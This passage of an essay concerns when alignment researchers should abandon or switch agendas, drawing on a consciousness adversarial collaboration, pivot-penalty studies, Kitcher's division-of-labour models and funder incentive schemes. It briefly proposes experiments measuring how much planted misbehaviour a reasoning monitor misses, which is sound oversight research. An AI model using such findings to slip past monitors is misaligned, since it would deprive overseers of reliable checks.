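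The proponents and a neutral group agreed on the experiment, what each theory predicted, and what would count as passing or failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before the results appeared. The neutral teams then showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy.

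Ferrante and colleagues did not let the proponents collect or analyse the data. For the two kinds of scan, they used data from a third of the participants to settle the details of the analysis, added those details to the public plan, and only then analysed the rest. This is a good example of openly revising a commitment before the answer is known.

| What the teams tested | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
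| Which areas hold information about what a person sees | The back of the brain did, and adding frontal activity gave no better readings, as predicted | Frontal areas held the category of the image but not, reliably, its orientation |
| How long they hold it | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image, as predicted, but information about orientation faded | A frontal burst came when the image appeared, but not when it vanished |
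| Which areas act in step | The predicted lasting synchrony at the back did not appear | Frontal synchrony did not appear on the agreed measure, but did on an exploratory one |

GNWT's most serious failure was the missing burst of activity when the image vanished. None of the 655 frontal electrodes showed the predicted activity both when the image appeared and when it vanished. The same method found that pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so it could detect it. IIT's most serious failure was the missing synchrony, but that result is weaker evidence because only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas involved, compared with 472 in frontal areas.

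### What the proponents did with the results

The neutral group gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Each side of the argument then offered its own interpretation.

IIT's proponents objected that the teams had departed from the plan on the test that IIT failed. The plan was to use electrodes that responded selectively to one category of image and stayed active throughout the display, but the final analysis also included electrodes that were active for only part of it. The proponents argued that this brought in areas less likely to matter for consciousness, and might partly explain why the synchrony looked brief. Ferrante and colleagues report that they relaxed the rule because they had so few electrodes, and that the stricter rule gave similar results.

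This defence was legitimate because the proponents pointed to a written rule, so others could check whether breaking it had mattered. Apparently it had not mattered much. Critics could not have checked a defence that relied on an unwritten assumption.

GNWT's proponents also published their own interpretation of the data, according to a later commentary, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. The commentary draws a lesson more about measurement than about theorists' stubbornness. It treats the results as a sign that theories of consciousness share predictions about the brain, so one measurement bears on several theories at once.

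Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that a theory could survive a failed test. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core, which is hard to test directly, and a claim about where in the brain the core operates. A proponent can change the claim about the brain and keep the core, as Lakatos described. This is reasonable if, before the test, she was much more confident in the core than in the location.

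The collaboration therefore had nearly everything that the alignment documents lacked: stated assumptions, measurable signs, a pass mark and neutral judges. But the main article does not report how confident each proponent was before and after the test, or mention any agreement on what anyone would stop studying. Ferrante and colleagues write that the field urgently needs a formal way to combine results from predictions of different importance. In this test, they counted a theory as passing if the evidence supported it for any one of several features, such as the image's category or orientation.

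Greenblatt and Pachocki disagreed about Astra partly because no one had set a limit beforehand. In the consciousness experiment, people had set limits beforehand but disagreed about how much a failure mattered. A monitoring group that agrees on a test of its monitor should expect to disagree about how much failing it matters.

Work on both theories continues. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in monkeys and mice. Its authors include IIT's best-known proponents, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch. It would have been unreasonable to expect proponents to abandon either theory after one experiment, but they notably kept agreeing to tests they could fail.

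### Departures from a written plan

Scientists preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. This resembles an advance commitment, although it commits them only to an analysis. The consciousness experiment and McDiarmid's dissertation both departed from their preregistered plans and disclosed it.

Besides relaxing the rule on electrodes, Ferrante and colleagues kept three patients who performed slightly below the agreed minimum on the task, because recordings from inside the skull are so rare. They list their departures from the plan in a supplement. McDiarmid excluded 14 participants whom the experimenters had shown too many studies and, in some comparisons, dropped the answers that no normal curve could fit. Neither exclusion was in the plan. McDiarmid also ran several extra analyses and labelled them as such.

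The planned analysis suggested that people with a personal stake in a finding update more than others when a replication fails. One of those extra analyses, which compared people with equal starting confidence, suggested that they update slightly less. An author could have chosen whichever answer looked better, but because the plan was public, readers can see which analysis came first.

Two studies cannot show how often scientists depart from their plans, especially since both teams made unusual efforts to be open. The studies do show that a departure can be sensible, and that readers need the original plan and a list of changes to judge it. Likewise, a group that promised to drop a research agenda and then decides to keep it should publish the original promise alongside its reasons.

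Scientists can also change their minds in a questionnaire without doing so publicly. A psychologist can tell a researcher that she now gives a famous effect a 28% chance of being real, and still cite it. Admitting doubts about one's own published work is even harder. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports on psychology's Loss-of-Confidence Project, which deals with such doubts.

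### What scientists lose by changing subject

A researcher who has publicly changed her mind still has to change her work. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, Nature, 2025) found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the more steeply the impact of their new work fell. The study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*. The penalty held across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and it has grown over time.

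The COVID-19 pandemic was a partial test of what happens when the world suddenly needs research on a new subject, and many researchers turned to the disease. According to a press release from Nature Asia, their papers generally had a high impact because people badly needed the information, but the impact was much lower for authors whose earlier research was further from the subject. Moving to a new subject can therefore be worthwhile despite this disadvantage.

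An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper objected in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) that the rewards of a move might arrive late or journals' preferences might have changed, and that the analysis relies on journals instead of fields. The reviewer also thought that Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. Citations are also a difficult measure to use for alignment research because they count how much attention a paper receives, and a paper that helps one developer fix a dangerous flaw might receive few.

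Part of the penalty may come from how others judge a newcomer. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty already at admission to doctoral programmes, before applicants have had time to build the expertise and networks that established scientists lose by moving. A letter of recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of it, but applicants with such letters may also be better prepared, so the letter's own effect may be smaller. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work.

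In the earlier worked example, a new doctoral student had a switching cost near zero. That now looks too low for a student who must enter a new discipline. It may still be about right for one who moves from monitoring language models to testing their behaviour, because both draw on much of the same training.

Scientists also gain by staying in their specialty. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared each researcher with herself at other times and found that an increase in specialisation of one standard deviation went with 25.7% more impact per paper. The gain was smaller for experienced researchers but never became a loss.

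### When staying costs more than moving

These findings all concern scientists whose old subject still existed. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studies how machine-learning researchers fared when their field's methods changed. After 2013, deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers, displaced much of what they had been doing. Researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers, but after 2013 those papers had less impact. The result held under other measures of persistence and after controlling for each topic's popularity.

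The penalty for staying built up gradually over the decade, so a researcher who waited for her own citations to fall would have had no clear warning, and her steady output would have reassured her. Paper counts are therefore a poor sign that an agenda is healthy. The slow build-up is also a reason to base a trigger on what the leading AI systems are like, since they will probably change before a research group's reputation does.

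The pivot penalty and the penalty for persistence can both be real. As an invented example, suppose a paper on a researcher's usual subject gets ten citations and one on a new subject gets seven because she is a newcomer, so she should stay. If a paradigm change then halves interest in the old subject, a paper on it gets five citations, while one on the new subject still gets seven. She should now move, even though the newcomer's penalty is as large as before.

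The people who stayed in older branches of machine learning may have had the least to gain by leaving. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* acknowledges this possibility and makes no claim about how much any particular researcher should have changed. Impact may also have followed fashion, because a field that adopts new methods also changes how it judges work. In alignment, the loss from staying could be more concrete, because a method might stop working.

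*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that those with more varied knowledge and collaborators changed their subjects more. The study was observational, so people who like change may also seek out varied collaborators. If the variety does help, a group could make it easier to switch, years before any trigger occurs, by giving each member a small project outside the main agenda.

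### What it takes to move a scientist

Economists can also estimate switching costs from the funding scientists accept to change subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but some programmes reserve money for a narrow subject chosen by the agency. In a 2019 article for the London School of Economics (LSE), Myers gives the treatment of opioid abuse and brain tumours in children as examples, and says such programmes usually offer $2–3 million each. Myers used data on who applied to these and other programmes to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their previous subjects.

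Getting scientists to make even a small change of direction requires substantial funding, and Myers concludes that "the switching costs of science are large". A 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a funder had to offer four times as much money, or about $1 million more a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which the draft calls a qualitatively small difference.

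The estimate of $1 million a year covers more than the cost of learning a new subject. Scientists competing for a reserved grant may not win it, so the grant has to be large enough to make up for that risk. They also apply without any particular reason to think their present work has failed. An alignment researcher who believed her agenda rested on a false assumption would need less persuading, and a computer scientist changing agendas has no laboratory animals or specialised equipment to replace. These differences suggest the estimate is too high for alignment researchers, though nobody can say by how much.

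Paying scientists to change subjects may be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. The published version of Myers's study finds that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because the scientists who pursue them are more productive. The draft found only that directed and undirected research offered similar value.

Scientists also change subjects when staying becomes risky. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and foreign influence that put pressure on researchers with links to China. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) finds that scientists turned to new topics in response to US-China tensions, although the formal structure of American science had not changed. This suggests that a penalty for staying can move people in practice as well as in the earlier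 calculation. It also suggests that pressure can drive scientists out of a subject for reasons unrelated to its merits.

### Which explanation has the most support

The one study that compared scientists' predictions about their beliefs with what they later believed does not support the claim that researchers rarely honour such commitments. If anything, McDiarmid's psychologists changed their beliefs more than they had predicted. The claim remains untested for changes of subject. None of the scientists in the studies of pivoting had promised to move, so the data show how strong the temptation to stay would be, but not how many people would stay after promising to move.

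The best-supported reason why a researcher might break her word is that changing subjects would set her back. The evidence comes from tens of millions of papers and from how scientists respond to real money, and it is consistent across many fields. But the size of the setback can differ greatly between agendas, and after a paradigm change, staying may set her back more than switching, as happened in machine learning.

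The psychologists responded too weakly to evidence, at least by the Bayesian model's standard, and personal investment explained little of this bias. They had also predicted a weak response. An advance commitment would correct the bias only if someone else checked its numbers.

Vague conditions weaken the alignment documents, most of which set no measurable limit. The consciousness experiment shows that precise conditions are not enough if nobody has agreed on what should happen when they are met. The lack of agreement is probably easier to fix than the other problems, since it only takes another paragraph in the document that sets the conditions.

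Fear for reputation is harder to assess. McDiarmid's participants risked nothing by changing their minds, and the consciousness experiment did not measure how much admitting a failure would harm a theorist. The small effect of personal investment is weak evidence that this fear has little influence. Doctoral applicants face a penalty for changing discipline, which suggests that moving has disadvantages even for people without a reputation to protect, but it doesn't show that established scientists are unafraid.

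None of these studies sampled alignment researchers. Machine-learning researchers after 2013 are the nearest comparison, and they didn't face the kind of deadline that alignment researchers expect.

Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI's models could be used to collect the missing data. Before the result appears, someone could ask researchers who work on monitoring how confident they are in the method, how confident they would be after each possible finding, and what share of their projects over the next year would concern it. Afterwards, the organisers would privately ask the same people again and compare their answers with their publications and current projects. If the researchers' confidence fell as they had predicted but their projects stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be the difficulty of switching projects. If they doubted the method in private but defended it in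 public, fear for their reputations would be a better explanation.

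## Spreading research across paradigms instead of switching

A researcher who keeps a promise to leave her agenda gives up years of expertise. A research community can avoid some of that loss if different people prepare for different kinds of AI from the start. As evidence arrives, funders and group leaders can send money and newcomers to whichever agenda has become more promising, while most established researchers stay where they are. Philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of how to divide researchers this way.

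### Why a community should not all back the likeliest approach

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with a fable about chemistry. In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, and by 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that at noon on 23 April 1787 an experiment by Lavoisier lowers the support for the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston that morning and switch to the new chemistry soon afterwards. Each chemist has judged the evidence correctly, but both before and after the switch, nobody is working on a theory that has almost as much support as the one they all chose.

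Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. A scientist can think a theory is probably false and still do more good by working on it, because few others are. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks the community was better off because he did. Similarly, an alignment researcher can put the chance of a paradigm change at 30% and still spend all her time preparing for one.

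Kitcher's main model concerns two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. All the chemists agree that X-ray photographs give a single chemist a better chance than guessing and building models, so they all use X-rays. The first few chemists to use X-rays add a lot to the group's chance of success, but later ones add less. At some point the next chemist would help more by building models.

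### An example with twenty researchers

To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. This assumption suits a choice between paradigms, since the first powerful AI will either be LLM-like or not.

In this invented example, n of the N = 20 alignment researchers work on the current agenda and the rest work on an alternative. Let p be the probability that the first powerful AI will not be LLM-like. If the AI is of the kind an agenda assumes, m researchers on that agenda have a chance of 1 − e^(−km) of finding a method that works. With k = 0.1, each extra researcher removes about a tenth of the remaining chance of failure, so ten researchers have a 63% chance and twenty have an 86% chance. Nothing transfers between the agendas, and moving is free. The community's overall chance of success is

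(1 − p)(1 − e^(−kn)) + p(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

The best split is the one at which an extra researcher would add the same amount to either agenda:

(1 − p) k e^(−kn) = p k e^(−k(N − n))

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Kitcher's formula for the best number on the current agenda:

n = N/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 2k

At p = 30%, n is 14.2, so 14 researchers should work on the current agenda and six on the alternative. A fifteenth person on the current agenda would add 1.6 percentage points to the chance of success, slightly less than the 1.7 points the sixth person adds on the alternative.

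| Probability of a paradigm change | Best split (current / alternative) | Chance of success with the best split | Chance if all 20 stay on the current agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 / 0 | 78% | 78% |
| 30% | 14 / 6 | 66% | 61% |
| 50% | 10 / 10 | 63% | 43% |
| 63% | 7 / 13 | 64% | 32% |
| 87% | 0 / 20 | 75% | 11% |

The sign in the earlier worked example raised a researcher's estimate from 30% to 63%. Here, seven of the 20 researchers should switch agendas in response to it. If all 20 switched, the chance of success would be 55%, slightly below the 56% if nobody switched. A researcher who ignored the others would switch once her estimate passed 50%, but if all 20 follow that rule, they repeat the chemists' mistake.

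The formula depends on the logarithm of the odds, so a given Bayes factor moves the same number of researchers whatever the starting estimate, until one agenda is empty. A factor of 4 moves ln(4)/0.2, or about seven. If the sign fails to appear, about four should move in the opposite direction. A community could therefore publish in advance how many researchers should move for each sign, so that no single researcher has to carry out the commitment alone.

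Much of the shift between agendas could come from newcomers. If a fifth of the researchers leave the field each year and every replacement joins the alternative agenda, the current one shrinks from 14 people to seven in about three years. Nobody has to change subject, but the shift might come too late.

### Who would work on the less likely agenda

In Kitcher's account, selfish scientists may divide their effort better than high-minded ones. Suppose a prize goes to whichever method succeeds, with everyone who worked on it equally likely to win. Some scientists will then choose the less promising method because they would compete with fewer people for the prize. If a few people are enough to bring a method close to its full potential, the number of scientists working on each method settles roughly in proportion to its prospects.

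In the example, this works if k is 0.5, which means that each researcher adds much more. At p = 30%, prize-seekers settle at 14 on the current agenda and six on the alternative, which gives a 98% chance of success, compared with 99% for the best split of 11 and nine. It fails if k is 0.1. A researcher among 20 on the current agenda has a 3.0% chance of the prize and would have 2.9% if she were alone on the alternative, so nobody leaves. The community then has a 61% chance of success, compared with 66% for the best split.

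Kitcher describes a similar trap for methods that produce nothing until many people use them, since one person switching alone cannot make such a method worthwhile. His remedy is a laboratory director who can switch a whole laboratory to the method at once.

Scientists usually get credit for being first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this priority rule is especially good at allocating effort among research programmes to benefit society. Rubin and Schneider (2021) explain in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that scientists in his model weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they could expect from it. More of them join the programme that is likelier to succeed, but not all of them do.

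The argument assumes that the first reported discovery is real. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, points out that scientists get credit on publication, before anyone has repeated the work. In one large project, only about 39% of psychology findings held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The biotechnology firm Amgen could reproduce the findings of only 11% of 53 landmark cancer papers, and other scientists had cited the papers that failed about as often as those that succeeded. In alignment research, nobody can fully test a method for a kind of AI that does not exist, so credit might also go to whoever describes such a method most persuasively.

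Rubin and Schneider also object that credit comes from individual scientists, not from the community as a whole. Scientists credit people they have heard of, which favours the well-connected and can move the division of effort away from the best one. Researchers preparing for an unfashionable paradigm would probably have fewer connections to the rest of the field, so they may expect less credit than they would get in Strevens's model.

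A researcher can also divide her own time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* mention a 1996 model by Rueger in which risk-averse scientists do best by splitting their time between lines of research. A monitoring researcher, for example, could spend one day a week on systems that do not write out their reasoning.

### When shared results end exploration too early

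Even a community that starts out divided may not stay divided. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives the example of four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. Doctors already understand the old treatment, so more work on it would not show which is better.

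The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to count slightly against it. Each result was 40% likely if the new treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse, so together they have a Bayes factor of 4/9. After the four researchers share the results, their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and the mistake is never corrected. When the new treatment is better, this happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 56% and she would have run another test.

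Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each case 10,000 times. When every researcher saw everyone's results, groups reached an answer much faster but were wrong more often than when researchers were arranged in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In a ring, a run of unlucky results misleads a few people while others keep collecting evidence.

Zollman's simulations are weak support for keeping results private. Their two options had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated them with success rates of up to 70% for the better option and groups of four to 100 researchers. Seeing fewer of each other's results helped only when the problem was very hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the options. Otherwise it only slowed the researchers down.

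Zollman's historical example is also disputed. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, using a method that could not detect the relevant kind. On the usual account, his study persuaded researchers to stop looking for a bacterial cause of stomach ulcers. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found that a bacterium was the major cause. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. They suspect that other historical cases of harm from too much sharing may be hard to find.

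The risk in the four-researcher example comes from everyone acting on the shared evidence in the same way. If a funder had paid one researcher to keep testing the new treatment, all four could have shared everything without abandoning it for good. A researcher stubborn enough to keep testing it would have a similar effect. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) argues that a community can preserve its differences either by limiting information or by having members with extreme beliefs, but if it does both, its members never agree.

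These models apply better to failing methods than to paradigm changes. If every group had dropped sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind's result, nobody would have found out whether better training could rescue them. But researchers learn which kind of AI is coming mainly from what developers build. If a community's forecast changed and it moved everyone off an alternative paradigm, it would stop learning whether its methods for that paradigm work, though it would still get evidence about whether that paradigm is coming.

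### Hedges that alignment researchers have proposed

Anthropic's plan for easy, intermediate and hard scenarios hedges against uncertainty about how difficult alignment will be. Developers can mostly improve their existing methods if alignment is easy, but if it is very hard, research might be most useful as evidence that persuades people to stop development. All three scenarios could involve large language models, so a company might prepare well for each and still be unready for another kind of AI. Anthropic has also weakened its preparation for the hard case by rewriting its pledge to pause, so its response now depends partly on what its competitors do.

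The alignment researcher John Wentworth recommends looking for principles that will carry over to the next paradigm. A field can solve many small problems within one paradigm and make no progress on its hardest problem. If only a new paradigm can solve that problem, much of the earlier work may lose its value when the paradigm changes. Principles that hold for any system would still be useful, and researchers looking for them don't have to guess which kind of AI comes next. Examples of this approach include ARC's conjecture about every architecture and MIRI's past work on idealised reasoners.

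One objection is that researchers usually discover which principles carry over only after the paradigm changes. A principle that holds for both transformers and state-space models could still fail for a system that learns to act before it learns language. Researchers can partly address this by testing a proposed principle on very different existing systems, such as a language model and a game-playing program like AlphaZero. A principle that passes may still be too general to help build a particular safe system.

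Another objection is that AI may take over most alignment research before the paradigm changes. If so, researchers could concentrate on making language models trustworthy and leave later paradigms to the models. But someone would still have to judge whether the models' work holds beyond the current paradigm, and errors in plausible work can be hard to spot. People who had spent years looking for general principles would be better able to do this.

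### How much effort depends on the current paradigm

Most alignment researchers study large language models, but the share of their work that a paradigm change would make useless is smaller and much harder to estimate. Lists of agendas are a poor guide because an agenda with two people gets one entry, the same as an agenda with a hundred. Companies rarely say how many people work on each project, and some research is private, as most of MIRI's was.

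The definition of "depends" matters even more than the headcount. The numbers of people and the losses in the next table are invented to show how the estimate works, though the losses reflect the earlier discussion of which methods would transfer.

| Type of work | Researchers out of 100 | Share of value lost in a paradigm change |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests and deliberately misaligned models | 30 | 30% |
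| Interpretability | 25 | 50% |
| Training and oversight methods | 25 | 70% |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | 10 | 90% |
| Theory and work on other kinds of AI | 10 | 10% |

By this count, 90% of researchers work on language models, but a paradigm change would destroy only 49% of the value of the field's work. If theory and behavioural tests each had 20 people, the loss would fall only to 47%. If interpretability lost 90% of its value instead of 50%, the loss would rise to 59%. Better evidence on which methods transfer would therefore improve the estimate more than a more careful headcount.

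Any given division of effort is best only for a particular probability of a paradigm change. In the example with k at 0.1, putting a tenth of the researchers on the alternative is best if that probability is about 17%. Someone who thinks it is 30% should want three times as many people on the alternative. If k is 0.5, however, a tenth is the best share only if the probability is about 0.03%, and anyone who thinks a change is at all likely should want close to an even split. Nobody has measured k for alignment research, so the division alone can't show that the field hedges too little.

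### The case against hedging

Small teams lose depth when they divide. Kitcher also considers methods that produce little until enough people work on them. If an agenda needs 12 people to reach full potential, two people achieve only 7% of what 12 would under his formula. With p at 30%, a field of ten people should put all ten on the current agenda. A field of 20 should put 11 on the current agenda and nine on the other, which gives a 94% chance of success, compared with 70% if all 20 work on the current one. Adding one or two people to an unfamiliar agenda to appear prepared is the worst of these choices.

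However, a team should choose its agenda by looking at the whole field. Even in the first example, where no critical mass is needed, a team of five that ignores everyone else should not divide at 30%. But if 15 other researchers already work on the current agenda, all five should work on the alternative. Each team can specialise while the field still hedges, as long as the teams know what the others are doing.

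Hedging also makes less sense if dangerous AI arrives soon, because it will then probably resemble today's systems. A researcher might think there is a 50% chance that it arrives within three years, and that the chance of a paradigm change is 10% if it does and 50% if it comes later. Her overall estimate of a paradigm change is then 30%, which suggests a split of 14 and six, but if dangerous AI arrives soon the best split is 20 and none.

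Kitcher accepts that urgency can justify concentrating. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each of two rival theories is true, and let π be the highest chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides and settles the question, it gains the smaller amount u₂. Dividing is better when

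πu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

With q₁ at 70%, q₂ at 30% and π at 60%, dividing research between the two theories is better if u₂ is more than two-thirds of u₁. If a delay halved the value of the eventual answer, it would be better to pursue only the more likely theory.

This is a reason for a smaller hedge now and perhaps a larger one later. In the example with two arrival dates, three years without dangerous AI would raise the researcher's estimate from 30% to 50%, even if she learned nothing else. Her community could therefore commit to moving towards an even split on a fixed date, which is about as precise as a trigger can be. Some people would need to work on the alternative before then so that newcomers could learn from them, and they would also be useful if the paradigm changed early.

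People who work on systems that do not exist yet get little feedback, which may be one reason MIRI took so long to give up its search for an alternative to gradient descent. Language-model researchers can learn something from an experiment within weeks, which probably makes each of them more productive. In the model, people working on the alternative would then have a lower k, so a small group of them would achieve less.

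Researchers who study today's models also lack the most important feedback, since nobody can yet test whether their methods work on much more capable systems. People disagree about how much current results reveal about later systems. There is even less feedback on kinds of AI that haven't been built, but researchers can get some by building small versions. Someone worried about models that keep learning after release could let a small model learn for a month and check whether its safety training survives. Someone worried about opaque reasoning could train a small recurrent-depth model and measure how much planted misbehaviour a monitor misses. These experiments could produce evidence against the methods of people preparing for a paradigm change, and would help the rest of the field judge whether to send them more people.

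## How funders could reward stopping and switching

A grantee who reports that her agenda is failing will probably lose her grant, so she has a reason to say nothing while the evidence is still open to dispute. Her funder wants to know early, while some of the money can still be redirected.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people in her position often keep quiet. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* describes a simple game in which players with private information passed it on when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other player to react, and on average their expectations were correct. A grant review is very different from a laboratory game, but the result suggests that a funder could hear more bad news by reacting to it differently, as long as grantees know beforehand how it will react.

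### Paying for bad news

Levitt and Snyder (1997) modelled this problem in *Is No News Bad News?* for any employer whose worker is the first to learn whether a project is likely to succeed. They found that the contract must reward the worker for reporting bad news.

An invented case shows how large the reward has to be. A researcher has a year left on her grant, and the security of that year is worth £30,000 to her. If the project succeeds, she will get a renewal worth £100,000 to her. She has just learned privately that the chance of success is only 10%. If she says nothing, she can expect £30,000 + 10% × £100,000 = £40,000. If she tells the funder and it ends the grant, she gets nothing, so she will tell it only if it pays her at least £40,000. If stopping early saves the funder £150,000, it will still have £110,000 of that left after paying her £40,000. It should therefore pay, unless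 it values a 10% chance of success at more than £110,000.

The payment for bad news also weakens her incentive to work hard at the start. Suppose good news means a 60% chance of success, which makes continuing worth £90,000 to her, and hard work in the first year raises the chance of good news from 40% to 70%. If bad news brought her nothing, hard work would gain her 0.3 × £90,000, or £27,000. If bad news brings her £40,000, hard work gains her 0.3 × £50,000, or £15,000. If she needs to gain at least £20,000 for the effort to be worthwhile, the payment removes her reason to make it. The funder can restore that reason by offering a renewal worth about £134,000, but that also makes staying silent about bad news worth more to her, so the payment for bad news has to rise to about £43,000.

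In this example, a funder who relies on grantees' reports loses nothing by paying researchers who report bad news, because a researcher who hides it already collects the same £40,000. In Levitt and Snyder's more general model, an employer who steps in weakens the link between the worker's early effort and the project's outcome, which makes the outcome a poorer basis for rewarding that effort. She can get the news for free only if she will not use it to change what happens to the project. If she can commit in advance, she lets some projects continue even though she expects them to lose money. For a research funder, this is an argument for stopping agendas that are clearly failing and leaving the marginal ones alone.

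### Tolerating early failure

A group that switches agendas will probably do badly at first, and its funder has to decide how to respond. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies how to pay people so that they will try something new. It finds that the best scheme tolerates or even rewards early failure, and rewards long-term success.

Suppose a familiar method gives a good result in half of all years. A new method has a 35% chance of giving a good result every year and a 65% chance of never giving one. A group that tries the new method for a year, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 good results in two years. A group that never tries it can expect 1.0, so trying it is slightly better.

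If the funder ends every grant that has no good result in its first year, the explorers can expect 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 good results and the cautious group 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so everyone will play safe. If the funder ignores the first year and rewards only a good result in the second, the explorers have a 67.5% chance of the reward and the cautious group has a 50% chance. The later reward is necessary because a funder that only forgave failure would also pay people who did nothing.

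Manso adds that the employer must commit to a long-term pay plan, job security and prompt feedback. For company managers, this could include share options that take years to mature and golden parachutes, which are large payments on dismissal. For researchers, a guaranteed salary after a triggered stop would offer similar protection on a smaller scale.

### Scientists at Howard Hughes and projects at ARPA-E

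The best-known evidence comes from American biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity that tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose grants have short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal. According to the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), the study included 73 scientists who received HHMI support in 1993, 1994 or 1995, and followed their work until 2006.

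The team gave more weight to NIH scientists whose records were most like those of the HHMI group, then compared how much each group changed after the HHMI appointments. To take an invented example, if the HHMI scientists went from two high-impact papers a year to five while the NIH scientists went from two to three, the estimated effect of the HHMI programme would be two extra papers a year. Azoulay and colleagues found that the HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and that their research changed direction in ways that suggest they were exploring new questions.

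HHMI chose these people because it thought they were exceptional, and it may have noticed promise that their records did not show. If so, some of the difference would have appeared without its money. HHMI and the NIH also differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show whether long reviews, freedom from deliverables or gentler renewals caused the difference. The study supports tolerance as a way to get people to start something new, but it did not measure whether anyone stopped a failing project sooner, and an alignment funder needs both.

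The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, is the better example of stopping. According to Physics Today, it made its first awards in the 2010 fiscal year and had a budget of $425 million by 2020, and its managers can quickly end a project that fails to progress. The US National Academies explain that the law requires programme directors, who serve renewable three-year terms, to recommend that the agency's head end projects that fall short of expectations.

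*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how ARPA-E manages risk. Most public research programmes intervene very little after making a grant. ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project, shrink it, or expand its budget or timetable. The paper treats these powers as "real options", meaning rights to act later without an obligation to do so.

Such options can make a risky project worth funding. Suppose a project costs £1 million a year for two years and has a 30% chance of producing something worth £5 million. Its expected value is £1.5 million, less than its £2 million cost. If the first year shows whether the project will work, the funder can spend the second million only in the 30% of cases that look good, and come out £0.2 million ahead on average. This may be why the agency can make unusual choices. In a separate study of how it selects projects, Goldstein and Kearney found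 that its directors tend to fund proposals on which expert reviewers disagree, with no significant loss in short-term performance.

The research on ARPA-E provides much less evidence about whether its managers stop the right projects, because an agency's records show which projects its staff ended but not what those projects would have achieved. The agency also funds technology with engineering targets, such as a cheaper battery, whereas an alignment method rarely has a target that everyone accepts.

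A funder could combine ARPA-E's readiness to stop projects with HHMI's tolerance for failure by ending projects quickly but continuing to support the people who ran them. ARPA-E's close supervision also reduces the problem in Levitt and Snyder's model, because a manager who follows the experiments doesn't depend on the grantee to admit that a project is failing. An alignment funder with one overworked officer for 30 grants does depend on grantees to admit this.

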